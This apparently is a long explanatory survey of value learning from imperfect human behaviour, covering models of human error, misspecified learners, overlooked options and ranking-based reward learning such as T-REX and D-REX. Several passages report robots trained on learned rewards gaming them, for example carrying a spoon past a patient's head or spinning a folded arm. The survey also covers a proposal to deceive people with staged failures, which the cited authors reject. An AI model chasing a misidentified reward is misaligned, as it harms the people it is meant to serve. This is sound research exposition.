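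Asking the demonstrator also requires assumptions. A policy covers everything a person does, including what they say, so the indifferent reading also accounts for the words "I wish I had scrubbed that pan". A designer who counts those words as evidence of a mistake is assuming that people who express regret usually mean it and are usually right. That assumption is reasonable, but it didn't come from the recordings.

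Examining a person's thoughts might help show which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet from an opponent who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls either way. Someone who could read her thoughts as a computer program would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from her opponent's behaviour. But nobody has labelled the variables in a brain the way programmers name the variables in a program.

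It is less clear how much a designer has to assume. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested that a few obvious facts might be enough. For example, someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich presumably didn't want to stab themselves with it, which the reader thought ruled out the reversed reading. Armstrong replied that any particular bad reading is easy to exclude, but a great many others remain. He thought that excluding them all would amount to specifying the right answer by hand. Neither proved their case, and the reader never stated the constraints precisely enough to test.

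Two more specific proposals would bias the learner in opposite directions. A commenter on *reward learning summary* suggested giving more weight to planners that would earn a high reward under a randomly chosen reward function, because evolution favours competent planners. This would count heavily against the indifferent and reversed readings. But a perfect planner would score highest, and it makes no mistakes, so the learner would tend to interpret the dirty pan as a preference. A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* would also assume that human values are simple. Since "clean the dishes" is simpler than "clean the dishes, but wash the wooden spoons by hand", a learner that relied too heavily on this assumption would dismiss the demonstrator's one real preference as a quirk of their planning.

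Models of human error supply assumptions of this kind, whether or not their designers describe them that way. Rankings of demonstrations provide another kind of evidence, but a learner still has to assume that the person ranking them knows which are better.

### Distorted perception and different worlds

The problem also arises between ordinary explanations, so excluding the strange, degenerate readings would not remove it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an AI system that always chooses what it believes is best and that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in a familiar environment. In one of their examples, the system recommends treatments for a disease that blood pressure influences. If the patients also start taking a drug that holds their blood pressure constant, an observer can't tell which treatment the system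 will favour, because two different beliefs about how the disease works fit its entire record and lead to opposite choices.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found a similar ambiguity in people who misperceive the results of their choices. Suppose a person tries two dishwasher detergents. One gets the plates clean 80% of the time and the other 50%, but the person doesn't know this and has to learn it by using them. They see 90% of successes as successes and also mistake 20% of failures for successes. The rate at which a detergent seems to work is

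perceived rate = 0.9 × true rate + 0.2 × (1 − true rate).

For the better detergent this is 0.72 + 0.04, or 76%, and for the worse one it is 0.45 + 0.10, or 55%. Suppose a second person has perfect perception and uses detergents that really do work 76% and 55% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that if the two people start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices.

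The proof works through the two people's choices in order. In the model, each person has a range of plausible success rates for each detergent, draws one rate at random from each range, and picks the detergent with the higher draw. The two people start with the same beliefs, so their first choices have the same probabilities. Each detergent is equally likely to seem to work for either person, so their beliefs change in the same way, and the same reasoning applies to every later choice. An observer who sees only the choices and starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely will still think so, however many choices they see.

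In this example the distortion narrows the gap between the detergents from 30 points to 21, but the better one still seems better. A stronger distortion can reverse the order. Suppose the person recognises only 30% of successes and mistakes 80% of failures for successes. The better detergent then seems to work 40% of the time and the worse one 55%, so the person gradually comes to prefer the worse one. An observer who assumes the person sees the results accurately would conclude that the worse detergent is better. Biechy and colleagues included a distortion of this size in their simulations, and a classifier trained on the choices identified the distorted person 50% of the time, no better than chance.

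The result depends on the observer not seeing how well the options work. In the simulations, an observer who saw the real outcomes could tell the two people apart, and a robot that can inspect the plates would often see the outcomes too. But the robot would need its own standard of cleanliness, because a person who accepts a slightly streaky plate may have overlooked the streaks or may not mind them. The model assumes that success is an objective fact, which the person perceives well or badly. This assumption is less suited to matters of taste than to facts that can be checked.

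### Staging failures to reveal a bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, a person with this bias recognises every success but may mistake a failure for one, and becomes more likely to do so as their confidence grows. In one simulation, four options worked 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the person's initial beliefs favoured the 50% option. They became trapped on that option in 1,824 of 4,000 runs. After 1,000 rounds, biased people had lost on average 17 times as much reward as unbiased people with the same initial beliefs. Whether an observer could detect this bias from choices alone is still an open question.

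An observer who can interfere can also deliberately make the person's favourite option fail. Suppose the person expects it to work 83% of the time, and is as confident in that estimate as they would be after about five successes and one failure. After 16 staged failures in a row, an unbiased person would expect it to work only 5/22, or 23%, of the time, while a person who saw every failure as a success would expect 21/22, or 95%. The unbiased person would probably switch to another option, and the biased one would almost certainly stay.

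In simulations where the observer could force people to keep using the option, about 16 staged failures were enough to classify them correctly 95% of the time. When people could choose freely, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased person experienced only 9.6 staged failures on average because they soon stopped using the option. For the forced version, Biechy and colleagues proved a much weaker guarantee, which requires 260 rounds.

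However, the simulated bias was extreme. With the settings behind those figures, a person who expected success 83% of the time would recognise only about one failure in 3,600. When the researchers weakened the bias so that such a person recognised about one in nine, the free-choice test didn't reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds, but the forced test still needed only about 24. They had no measurements from people, but they tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B. When its track record made it about 83% confident of success, it reported 35% of failures as successes. If human bias is closer to that level, the test would be considerably harder than the main simulations suggest.

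Staged failures do not always reveal a fixed distortion. Suppose a person misses some successes but always recognises a failure. They will see a staged failure as an unbiased person would, so no number of staged failures will distinguish the two. The person with the detergents, however, mistakes 20% of failures for successes. After 16 staged failures, they would have mistaken about three for successes. If they had started from the same 83% expectation, they would now expect the detergent to work about 37% of the time, compared with 23% for someone who recognised every failure. That difference should affect their choices, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how reliably a test could detect it.

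Even a reliable test could be a burden on the person being tested. Biechy and colleagues think that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, since people would become frustrated, lose trust or give up. They also say that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited" and recommend tests with consent, low stakes and evidence that the person can verify. But consent could make the test less accurate, because someone who knows that the observer may be staging failures has good reason to ignore them, and the test would count that as bias. A person who has used a detergent happily for ten years might reasonably suspect a fault in the machine before doubting the detergent.

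Showing the demonstrator real evidence, such as clean plates from the rack they think is broken, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't deceive them. But if they still leave the rack empty, the robot can conclude that they prefer it that way only by assuming that they believed the evidence.

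## Does it help to assume, or to learn, a model of how people err?

A value learner can't tell from behaviour alone which choices were mistakes, so it needs additional assumptions. Designers can write a model of human error by hand, using biases that psychologists have described, or have the learner infer the biases from data using a weaker assumption. In simulations, both approaches often recover rewards more accurately than treating every error as random noise. But the model has to include roughly the right kind of bias, because a wrong model can leave the learner worse off than if it had observed nobody. Few researchers have tested these methods on real people.

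### Writing the biases down

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Each candidate explanation specifies what the person wants, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations and how randomly they choose. The learner weights each candidate by how probable the observed actions would be if it were true.

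The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward d steps away seems worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias. This curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In one example, a person sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops on the way at a donut shop, even though an identical shop was closer to the starting point. A good planner who wanted donuts would have gone to the closer shop, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking, so a learner that assumes good planning can explain the trip only as noise.

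Suppose that k is 1, a donut is worth 3, and the closer donut shop is four steps from the start. The second shop is five steps from the start, and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, a donut from the closer shop seems worth 3/5, or 0.6, while a café meal with a true value of u seems worth u/8, so the person heads for the café if u is above 4.8. At the door of the second shop, the donut seems worth its full 3 and the café meal only u/3, so the person stops there if u is below 9. A "naive" person, who doesn't foresee this change of mind, would therefore set out for the café but stop at the second shop if the café meal were worth between 4.8 and 9. The learner can infer from a visit to the second shop that the person prefers the café.

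A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes would foresee the temptation and take a longer route that avoids the second shop. Evans and colleagues combined one such detour with two other trips that both ended at a donut shop. Their learner assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, although counting visits would suggest a preference for donuts.

They put the same question to 50 people, and 54% chose the café. The paper gives a margin of 7 points, but a 95% margin for 50 single answers would be about 14, so opinion in general may well be evenly split. Even so, about half of the 50 rejected the answer that counting visits would give. In another experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips to the café and learned that the walker knew the area. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of the donut trip. People without this background more often suggested that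 the walker didn't know about the closer shop, or liked the other one better. The learner's three leading explanations were the same as theirs.

The judges were real people, but the walker was fictional, so there was no true preference to check the answers against. The experiments therefore show that the learner interprets behaviour much as people do. That is useful, since Armstrong and Mindermann thought a designer might try to write down the assumptions people share about each other.

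A handwritten list of biases can still leave out the one that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. A learner that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

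### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by learning the planner. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They could adjust either the network or the rewards to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour while holding the other fixed.

This can't work without assumptions, so the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tested two further assumptions separately. In one version, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. It learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the other, the learner was given no rewards, but the researchers assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards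 together. When they skipped the first step, a robot using the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the possible reward, because nothing steered the learner away from interpretations such as the reversed one.

The demonstrators were all simulated, and moved around small grids with a few squares that gave positive or negative rewards. One planned perfectly, and the other five each had a different bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The table shows the average of the published results for each of the two groups, measured as the share of the possible reward that a robot earned when it planned using the inferred rewards.

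| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming noisy choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, planner learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

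Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, learning the planner worked better than the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, which fits the demonstrators without noise. For the perfect planner, the exact calculation earned 98.1%, while the two learned planners earned about 87% and 86%. When the perfect planner became noisy, the exact calculation earned only 8.7%, while the learned planners earned about 90%.

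The results without noise also suggest that most of these biases did little harm. A robot that sees where a demonstrator ends up can go there directly, even if the demonstrator took an odd route. The greasy pan is a harder case, because someone who always leaves it until morning never shows the robot the better outcome.

A person's biases also may not carry over from one task to another. Shah and colleagues assume that they do when the tasks are similar, but call this assumption very strong, since people may have separate rules of thumb for different kinds of work. For example, someone who puts off washing dishes may still pay bills promptly.

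### Mistakes can be informative

An irrational demonstrator can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and the belief that chance events are under one's control. In small random environments, seven of the eight made rewards easier to infer at some strength, if the learner modeled the irrationality correctly.

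One of their simulations involved a driver merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly however much they cared about speed, but those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about it. The learner started with four equally likely reward functions. Its uncertainty stayed about the same after watching the far-sighted drivers, but watching the short-sighted ones reduced it about as much as ruling out two of the four would have.

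Random errors can help for a similar reason. A perfectly careful person always puts glasses on the top rack, whether they care a little or a lot. If a person makes occasional errors and the learner knows their β, the learner can infer how much they care from how often they err.

The same behaviour misleads a learner that has the wrong model. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further away. A learner that attributes all errors to noise will conclude that the person doesn't value the large reward much more than the small one. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, learners that made this assumption about biased people sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. Using the wrong model generally harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did.

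A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that treated the person's errors as noise. In one test, the learner assumed that the person discounted the future steeply, when the person actually looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. It still did better than a learner that assumed noise. But a learner needed a precise model to get more information from an irrational person than from a rational one.

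Chan and colleagues used simulated people because testing the method on real people is circular. To score the learner, a researcher would have to know what the participants wanted, and inferring that from their behaviour or answers requires a theory of their biases. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people a goal, but that works only for goals that people will adopt for an experiment.

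### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates attempts to make the model more accurate from the question of how much inaccuracy a learner can tolerate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two seemingly conflicting answers to that question.

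They measure the inaccuracy by KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability. Predicting that someone will scrub the pan on 57% of evenings, when the true figure is 50%, gives a divergence of about 0.01.

Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, such as turning a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed model and a person's actual behavior can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For any recording and any assumed model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest possible, so it has no limit if the range of possible rewards is unlimited.

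The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording. If the recording showed a turn of 12.31 degrees, the person would be unusually likely to turn by exactly 12.31 degrees but would treat 12.30 and 12.32 normally. It is hard to think of a human bias that works like this.

The second answer excludes such cases by requiring the probability of each action to change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, if raising a reward has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues then prove that

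expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the reward changes. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The two theorems are compatible, since the first describes a contrived person and a particular recording, while the second assumes smooth behaviour and averages over the recordings that a person might produce.

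A limit that grows linearly can still be loose. Suppose the demonstrator prefers a clean pan by a reward gap of 0.28, which at β = 1 would lead them to scrub it on 57% of evenings. A habit of delay reduces this to 50%, so a learner that doesn't model the habit infers a gap of zero, an error of 0.28. If the learner allowed for any gap between −3 and 3, c would be about 0.035, and the theorem would guarantee only that the typical error is below about 0.75.

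The guarantee can become useless for people who look far ahead. Suppose a person has two possible actions, no reward is larger than 1, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 2%. If the learner assumes 1% instead, Hong and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the divergence is at most 200. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reaches a similar conclusion about discounting. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, so their result does not address the ambiguity that remains even when the planner is known.

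Their experimental results were more encouraging than these worst cases. In simulations with overconfident, short-sighted and half-trained demonstrators, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then had a learner infer the pad's position from the program's behaviour. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved the learner's model of the player from near-perfect towards the imitation.

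This is some of the best evidence that better models of real human error lead to better inferences, because the researchers knew the players' goal. But the learner had to find only one number, the position of the pad. It also used a model built from the players' own behaviour, which a designer wouldn't have for a new group of people.

### Options that people didn't consider

A learner can have the right model of how someone chooses but be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

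Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the shopper preferring the cheap packet and preferring the flashy one, with a gap of 2 either way. At β = 1, a shopper who noticed both would buy the flashy packet 88% of the time if they preferred it and 12% of the time if they didn't. After one purchase of the flashy packet, the robot assigns 88% probability to the shopper preferring flashy packaging, and after three it assigns 99.8%. If the shopper noticed only the flashy packet, they would have bought it whatever their preference, so the probability should still be 50%. The demonstrator who believes a rack is broken presents the same problem, because they don't consider using that rack.

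Freedman and colleagues simulated several ways in which the robot's list of options could differ from the person's. The worst errors occurred when the robot's list included a better option that the person didn't have and left out some options that the person did have. For example, a person might have only two routes to a goal, both long and through lava, and take the one with slightly less lava. If the robot doesn't know about the other route and wrongly assumes the person could have taken shorter, safer ones, it concludes that the person wants a long walk through lava.

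In their random tests, the robot lost about nine times as much reward, on average, with this combination as with a list that contained all the person's options plus a better one. They suggest that designers should err towards long lists. This makes the robot less likely to learn the opposite of the truth, but it wouldn't help the robot in the supermarket, whose list was already too long.

Modelling what people notice is a more direct approach. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that a driver attends to the few objects that seem worth the mental effort and plans as if nothing else were there. Drivers also have habits of attention, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice. The method estimates the strength of these habits from how the person drives.

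Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and tested whether a standard IRL learner could reproduce the behaviour. They gave the learner the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving over ice and adjust the driver's randomness and discounting. The best-fitting model drove much more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of two patches of ice that the original driver had used about equally. In this example, a false preference for ice couldn't fully account for a failure to notice it, so a designer might have realised from the poor fit that the model was wrong.

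Banerjee and colleagues then simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, and found that about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover each driver's habits of attention. The other cars followed paths that human drivers had taken, but the 215 drivers were all software. Because the researchers assumed that the reward was known, they did not infer preferences. A household robot would have to infer both habits and preferences at once, which they leave to future work.

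### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some errors disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a film viewer who tries several genres before finding out they like thrillers best. The paper proves results about what an observer could learn from such a person, but does not test them on real or simulated people.

It first assumes only that the viewer's average loss per film, compared with always watching the best genre, shrinks towards zero. An observer who always recommends the genre the viewer watched last will then do almost as well as the viewer. But the observer may learn only which genre is best. Someone who watches only thrillers might dislike everything else or might like every genre equally.

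An observer can learn more if the viewer's estimates converge on their true tastes and the viewer chooses according to the noisy-choice formula. If the viewer watches 73 thrillers and 27 comedies, and β is 1, the estimated reward gap between the two genres is ln(73/27), or about 1. The viewer's early experiments distort the count, but this distortion shrinks as the viewer watches more films.

This result depends on the viewer eventually getting things right, so it wouldn't help with someone who never tries the rack they believe is broken.

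### Models fitted to real people

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a more realistic planner on recordings of real people. In one task, 52 participants guided a pedestrian across a busy simulated road, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. The researchers trained several policies that shared one reward function but differed in how far ahead they planned. A second model estimated how much weight to give each policy in each situation, since people may plan less far ahead when a car is close.

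This increased the share of actions the learner predicted correctly from 55% to 65% in the crossing task and from 63% to 72% on the highway. A program that imitated the participants without inferring rewards did even better, predicting 69% of actions correctly in the crossing task and 79% on the highway.

Kim and colleagues' new method inferred rewards similar to the standard method's, with an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. When they repeated the new method with different random starting points, the correlations between runs were only slightly higher, at about 0.80 and 0.87. A better account of how people plan clearly improved the predictions, but the study doesn't show whether it brought the rewards closer to the participants' true preferences.

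Economists have much more experience inferring preferences from real behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Economists have used such methods to predict how Danish car owners would respond to different taxes and whether they would be better off. Machine-learning researchers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%. Both fields generally assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, and both often arrive at the same noisy-choice formula.

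But they interpret the formula differently. Much of the work on value learning treats the randomness as human error. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust describe, people choose the best option every time, and their behaviour looks random only because the analyst can't see everything they see. Suppose a person puts glasses on the top rack 73% of the time. A roboticist might treat the other 27% as slips and train the robot to use the top rack every time. An economist might suspect that the other glasses were too tall to fit there. Both would fit the same formula to the recordings and get the same numbers, so they would have to measure the glasses to find out who was right.

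## How can ranking flawed demonstrations reveal what the demonstrator wanted?

People who can't do a task well can often tell which of their attempts went better. Someone who has loaded a dishwasher badly all week may still know which evening the bowls came out cleanest. A learner with this ranking can look for what distinguishes the better attempts from the worse ones and pursue it further than the demonstrator managed. This can correct poor execution without a model of the demonstrator's errors. But the method relies on the ranker's judgement, and even a correct ranking can produce the wrong reward function.

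### Learning a reward from ranked runs

The best-known method of this kind is T-REX, or Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It has four steps:

1. Someone ranks whole demonstrations from worst to best.
2. The program repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a segment of the same length from each.
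3. It trains a neural network that gives every moment a reward, adjusting the network so that the segment from the higher-ranked run gets the larger total.
4. A reinforcement learning program trains a new policy to collect as much of this learned reward as possible.

In the third step, the network minimises the loss

L = − Σ log [ exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse))) ],

where R is the network's total reward for a segment and the sum runs over the sampled pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to segments. If the better segment's total is 2 higher, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, and if it is 2 lower, the pair adds 2.13.

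Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but they yield thousands of pairs of segments, which is enough to train a network. Some of the labels are wrong, though, because a bad run can contain a good stretch. For most of the video games they tested, Brown and colleagues also required the segment from the better run to start no earlier in its run than the other segment did in its own. Otherwise the network might learn to score the opening of a good game higher than the closing stages of a bad one.

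Ranking even one run strictly above another rules out a reward of zero everywhere, and with it the reading in which the demonstrator wants nothing. The ranking also rules out the reversed reading if the designer assumes that people give higher ranks to the runs they prefer. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that people act well.

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to run forward, using demonstrations from programs at early stages of training. In the hardest test with a two-legged "half-cheetah", the best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, and T-REX covered 46.9. On the Atari game Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221, although the researchers had hidden the on-screen score from the reward network. On Hero, a maze game with several objectives, T-REX scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

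The rankings came from several sources:

| Who gave the demonstrations | What determined the ranking | Tests in which T-REX beat the best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Partly trained programs, robot tasks | True reward | 7 of 8 |
| Partly trained programs, robot tasks | Order in which the program produced the runs while learning | 7 of 8 |
| Partly trained programs, Atari | Game score | 7 of 8 |
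| Partly trained programs, Atari | Majority votes of online workers | 5 of 8 |
| Human novices, Atari | Game score | 3 of 5 |

None of these tests combined human demonstrations with human rankings, the case that matters most for learning what people want. Ranking demonstrations by the order in which they were produced is promising because it suggests that a robot could learn from watching someone practise, but only if the person is improving.

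The online workers watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance. Each pair received six votes, and the researchers discarded ties and pairs for which the most common answer was "not sure". The remaining votes matched the game scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX scored almost nothing on the driving game Enduro, which had the 59% match, but on Beam Rider, with a 63% match, it did about as well as it had with correct rankings. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring runs in the ranking, and T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order.

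A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward is right. On Q\*bert, the learned reward poorly predicted the scores of better runs, but T-REX still scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The policy had found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed.

### What a ranking leaves open

A small example shows what a learner can and can't infer from a ranking. Suppose a robot carries cups of soup, and the person training it has the reward function

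reward = a × distance − b × spills.

The robot knows that only distance and spills matter, but not the values of a and b. The person demonstrates three runs and ranks them from worst to best: a distance of 2 with 3 spills, a distance of 4 with 2 spills, and a distance of 6 with 1 spill.

Each run in the ranking goes 2 further than the one before and spills one cup fewer, so every comparison gives the same constraint, 2a + b > 0. The person might care only about distance (b = 0) or only about avoiding spills (a = 0). They might even like spills, since a = 1 and b = −1 also satisfies the constraint. Adding more runs that follow the same pattern would not rule out any of these possibilities.

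The training procedure will still produce values for a and b. If their sizes have to add up to 1, the loss is smallest at a = 1 and b = 0, because distance varies more than spills and so separates the runs more clearly. A robot trained on that reward would hurry no matter how much soup it spilled.

Now the person adds a fourth run, with a distance of 6 and 3 spills, and ranks it below the run with a distance of 4 and 2 spills. Then 6a − 3b is less than 4a − 2b, so b is greater than 2a, which means one spill outweighs two units of distance. If the person also ranks the new run above the first one, which also had 3 spills but covered less distance, then a must be positive.

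The values a = 1 and b = 3 satisfy all of these comparisons. They also give a run with a distance of 7 and no spills a reward of 7, compared with 3 for the best demonstration. The robot has never seen such a run, but it now has reason to attempt one. The fourth run was poor, but the robot learned more from it than it would have from another good run that fit the earlier pattern, because the fourth run broke the correlation between going far and spilling little.

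### Correct comparisons, wrong reward

Real tasks have many more than two features, and a designer may not notice which of them vary together. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how badly reward learning can fail as a result. They ran simulated robots with varying amounts of random noise and compared every pair of 324 runs, for 52,326 comparisons. They labelled the comparisons using the true reward function, so none of the labels were wrong. They trained a reward network on the comparisons, checked it on new runs, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

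| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot should have reduced the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth. In most runs the spoon approached from the front, so moving it backwards nearly always brought it closer, and the network learned to reward backward movement. A robot maximising that reward carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, and the network scored this behaviour far above successful feeding. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to coincide with high reward in the training runs, and the robot learned to fold up its arm and spin.

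Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the network relies on features that accompany success without causing it. Testing the network on similar runs can't reveal the problem, because those features accompany success there too. The problem appears only when the robot seeks high rewards and reaches situations that the training runs never covered.

Missing information made the confusion worse. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so it was the reward network that needed information about the food. Labelling errors also did harm. In one test, a simulated user mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, and giving the network more of these comparisons appeared to make the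 robot worse. The hopping robot, by contrast, tolerated 15% errors, possibly because hopping forward depends mainly on a single feature, speed, which is hard to confuse with anything else. In Tien and colleagues' tests on the half-cheetah, whose reward is also mostly speed, the learned reward was clearly wrong only with the smallest dataset.

One remedy is to show the ranker what the robot has started doing, which in the soup example would be a fast run with many spills. When Tien and colleagues tried this, the robot still performed poorly after 50 rounds of retraining, each with added comparisons involving ten new runs from the latest policy. Removing irrelevant features from the network's input usually helped more. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position, which the network needed.

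### Making rankings by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations takes time, and many collections come unranked. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proposed generating the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then runs that policy with increasing noise, so that the policy takes a random action 2% of the time, then 25%, and so on up to 100%. D-REX ranks the less noisy runs higher and passes the ranked runs to T-REX.

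D-REX relies on the assumption that noise makes performance worse. Whatever disappears as noise increases is therefore probably something the demonstrator wanted, whatever becomes more common is probably unwanted, and whatever stays the same probably doesn't matter. For each Atari game, D-REX generated 100 ranked runs from ten demonstrations. Across seven Atari games and two simulated robot tasks, it beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. On the half-cheetah, one of the robot tasks, it scored 973 after learning from a single demonstration that scored 188.

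Brown, Goo and Niekum also proved when a learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. The condition is

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > e₁ + 2e₂ / (1 − γ),

where J is the total reward a policy earns and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. The term e₁ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, and e₂ is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment. Suppose that γ is 0.99, the best policy earns 100, and training works perfectly, so e₁ is 0. If the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the right-hand side is 2, and the robot will certainly beat any demonstrator who earns less than 98. With errors of up to 0.1, the guarantee covers only demonstrators who earn less than 80. Bad demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, which is hardly surprising. In practice nobody could check the condition without knowing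 the true reward.

A second result concerns how quickly comparisons reduce the ambiguity in the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a dividing line, as "b is greater than 2a" did for the soup. A random comparison rules out about half of the wrong weights that remain, so the number needed to remove x% of them is

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)).

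For 99%, k is 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough. This assumes that every comparison is correct and that the dividing lines are random, which Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge is infeasible in practice. The second assumption matters in the soup example, where all three comparisons among the first three runs ruled out the same half. The six comparisons in the full ranking of four runs leave about 7% of the possible ratios and signs of a and b, while six random comparisons would leave 1.6%. Noise may be a poor way to get varied comparisons, since a robot that acts at random will probably cover less distance and spill more, as in the first three runs.

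A more serious limitation of D-REX is that it can mistake a demonstrator's consistent errors for preferences. Suppose the demonstrator always stacks the bowls too tightly. The copy does the same, and only its random actions leave gaps between them. D-REX ranks the runs with gaps lower, so it would learn that tight stacking is good. It would also treat the demonstrator's habit of leaving the greasy pan until morning as a preference. The supporting theory assumes that the copy is equally likely to choose the best action in every situation, which describes slips reasonably well but not systematic biases.

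### How much worse does noise make things?

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, pointed out that it can therefore treat a run with almost no noise as half as bad as a completely random one. With three runs at 0%, 50% and 100% noise, and the rewards of the first and last fixed, D-REX's loss is smallest when the middle run's reward is exactly halfway between them. The same is true if the middle run has 1% noise, because the order hasn't changed.

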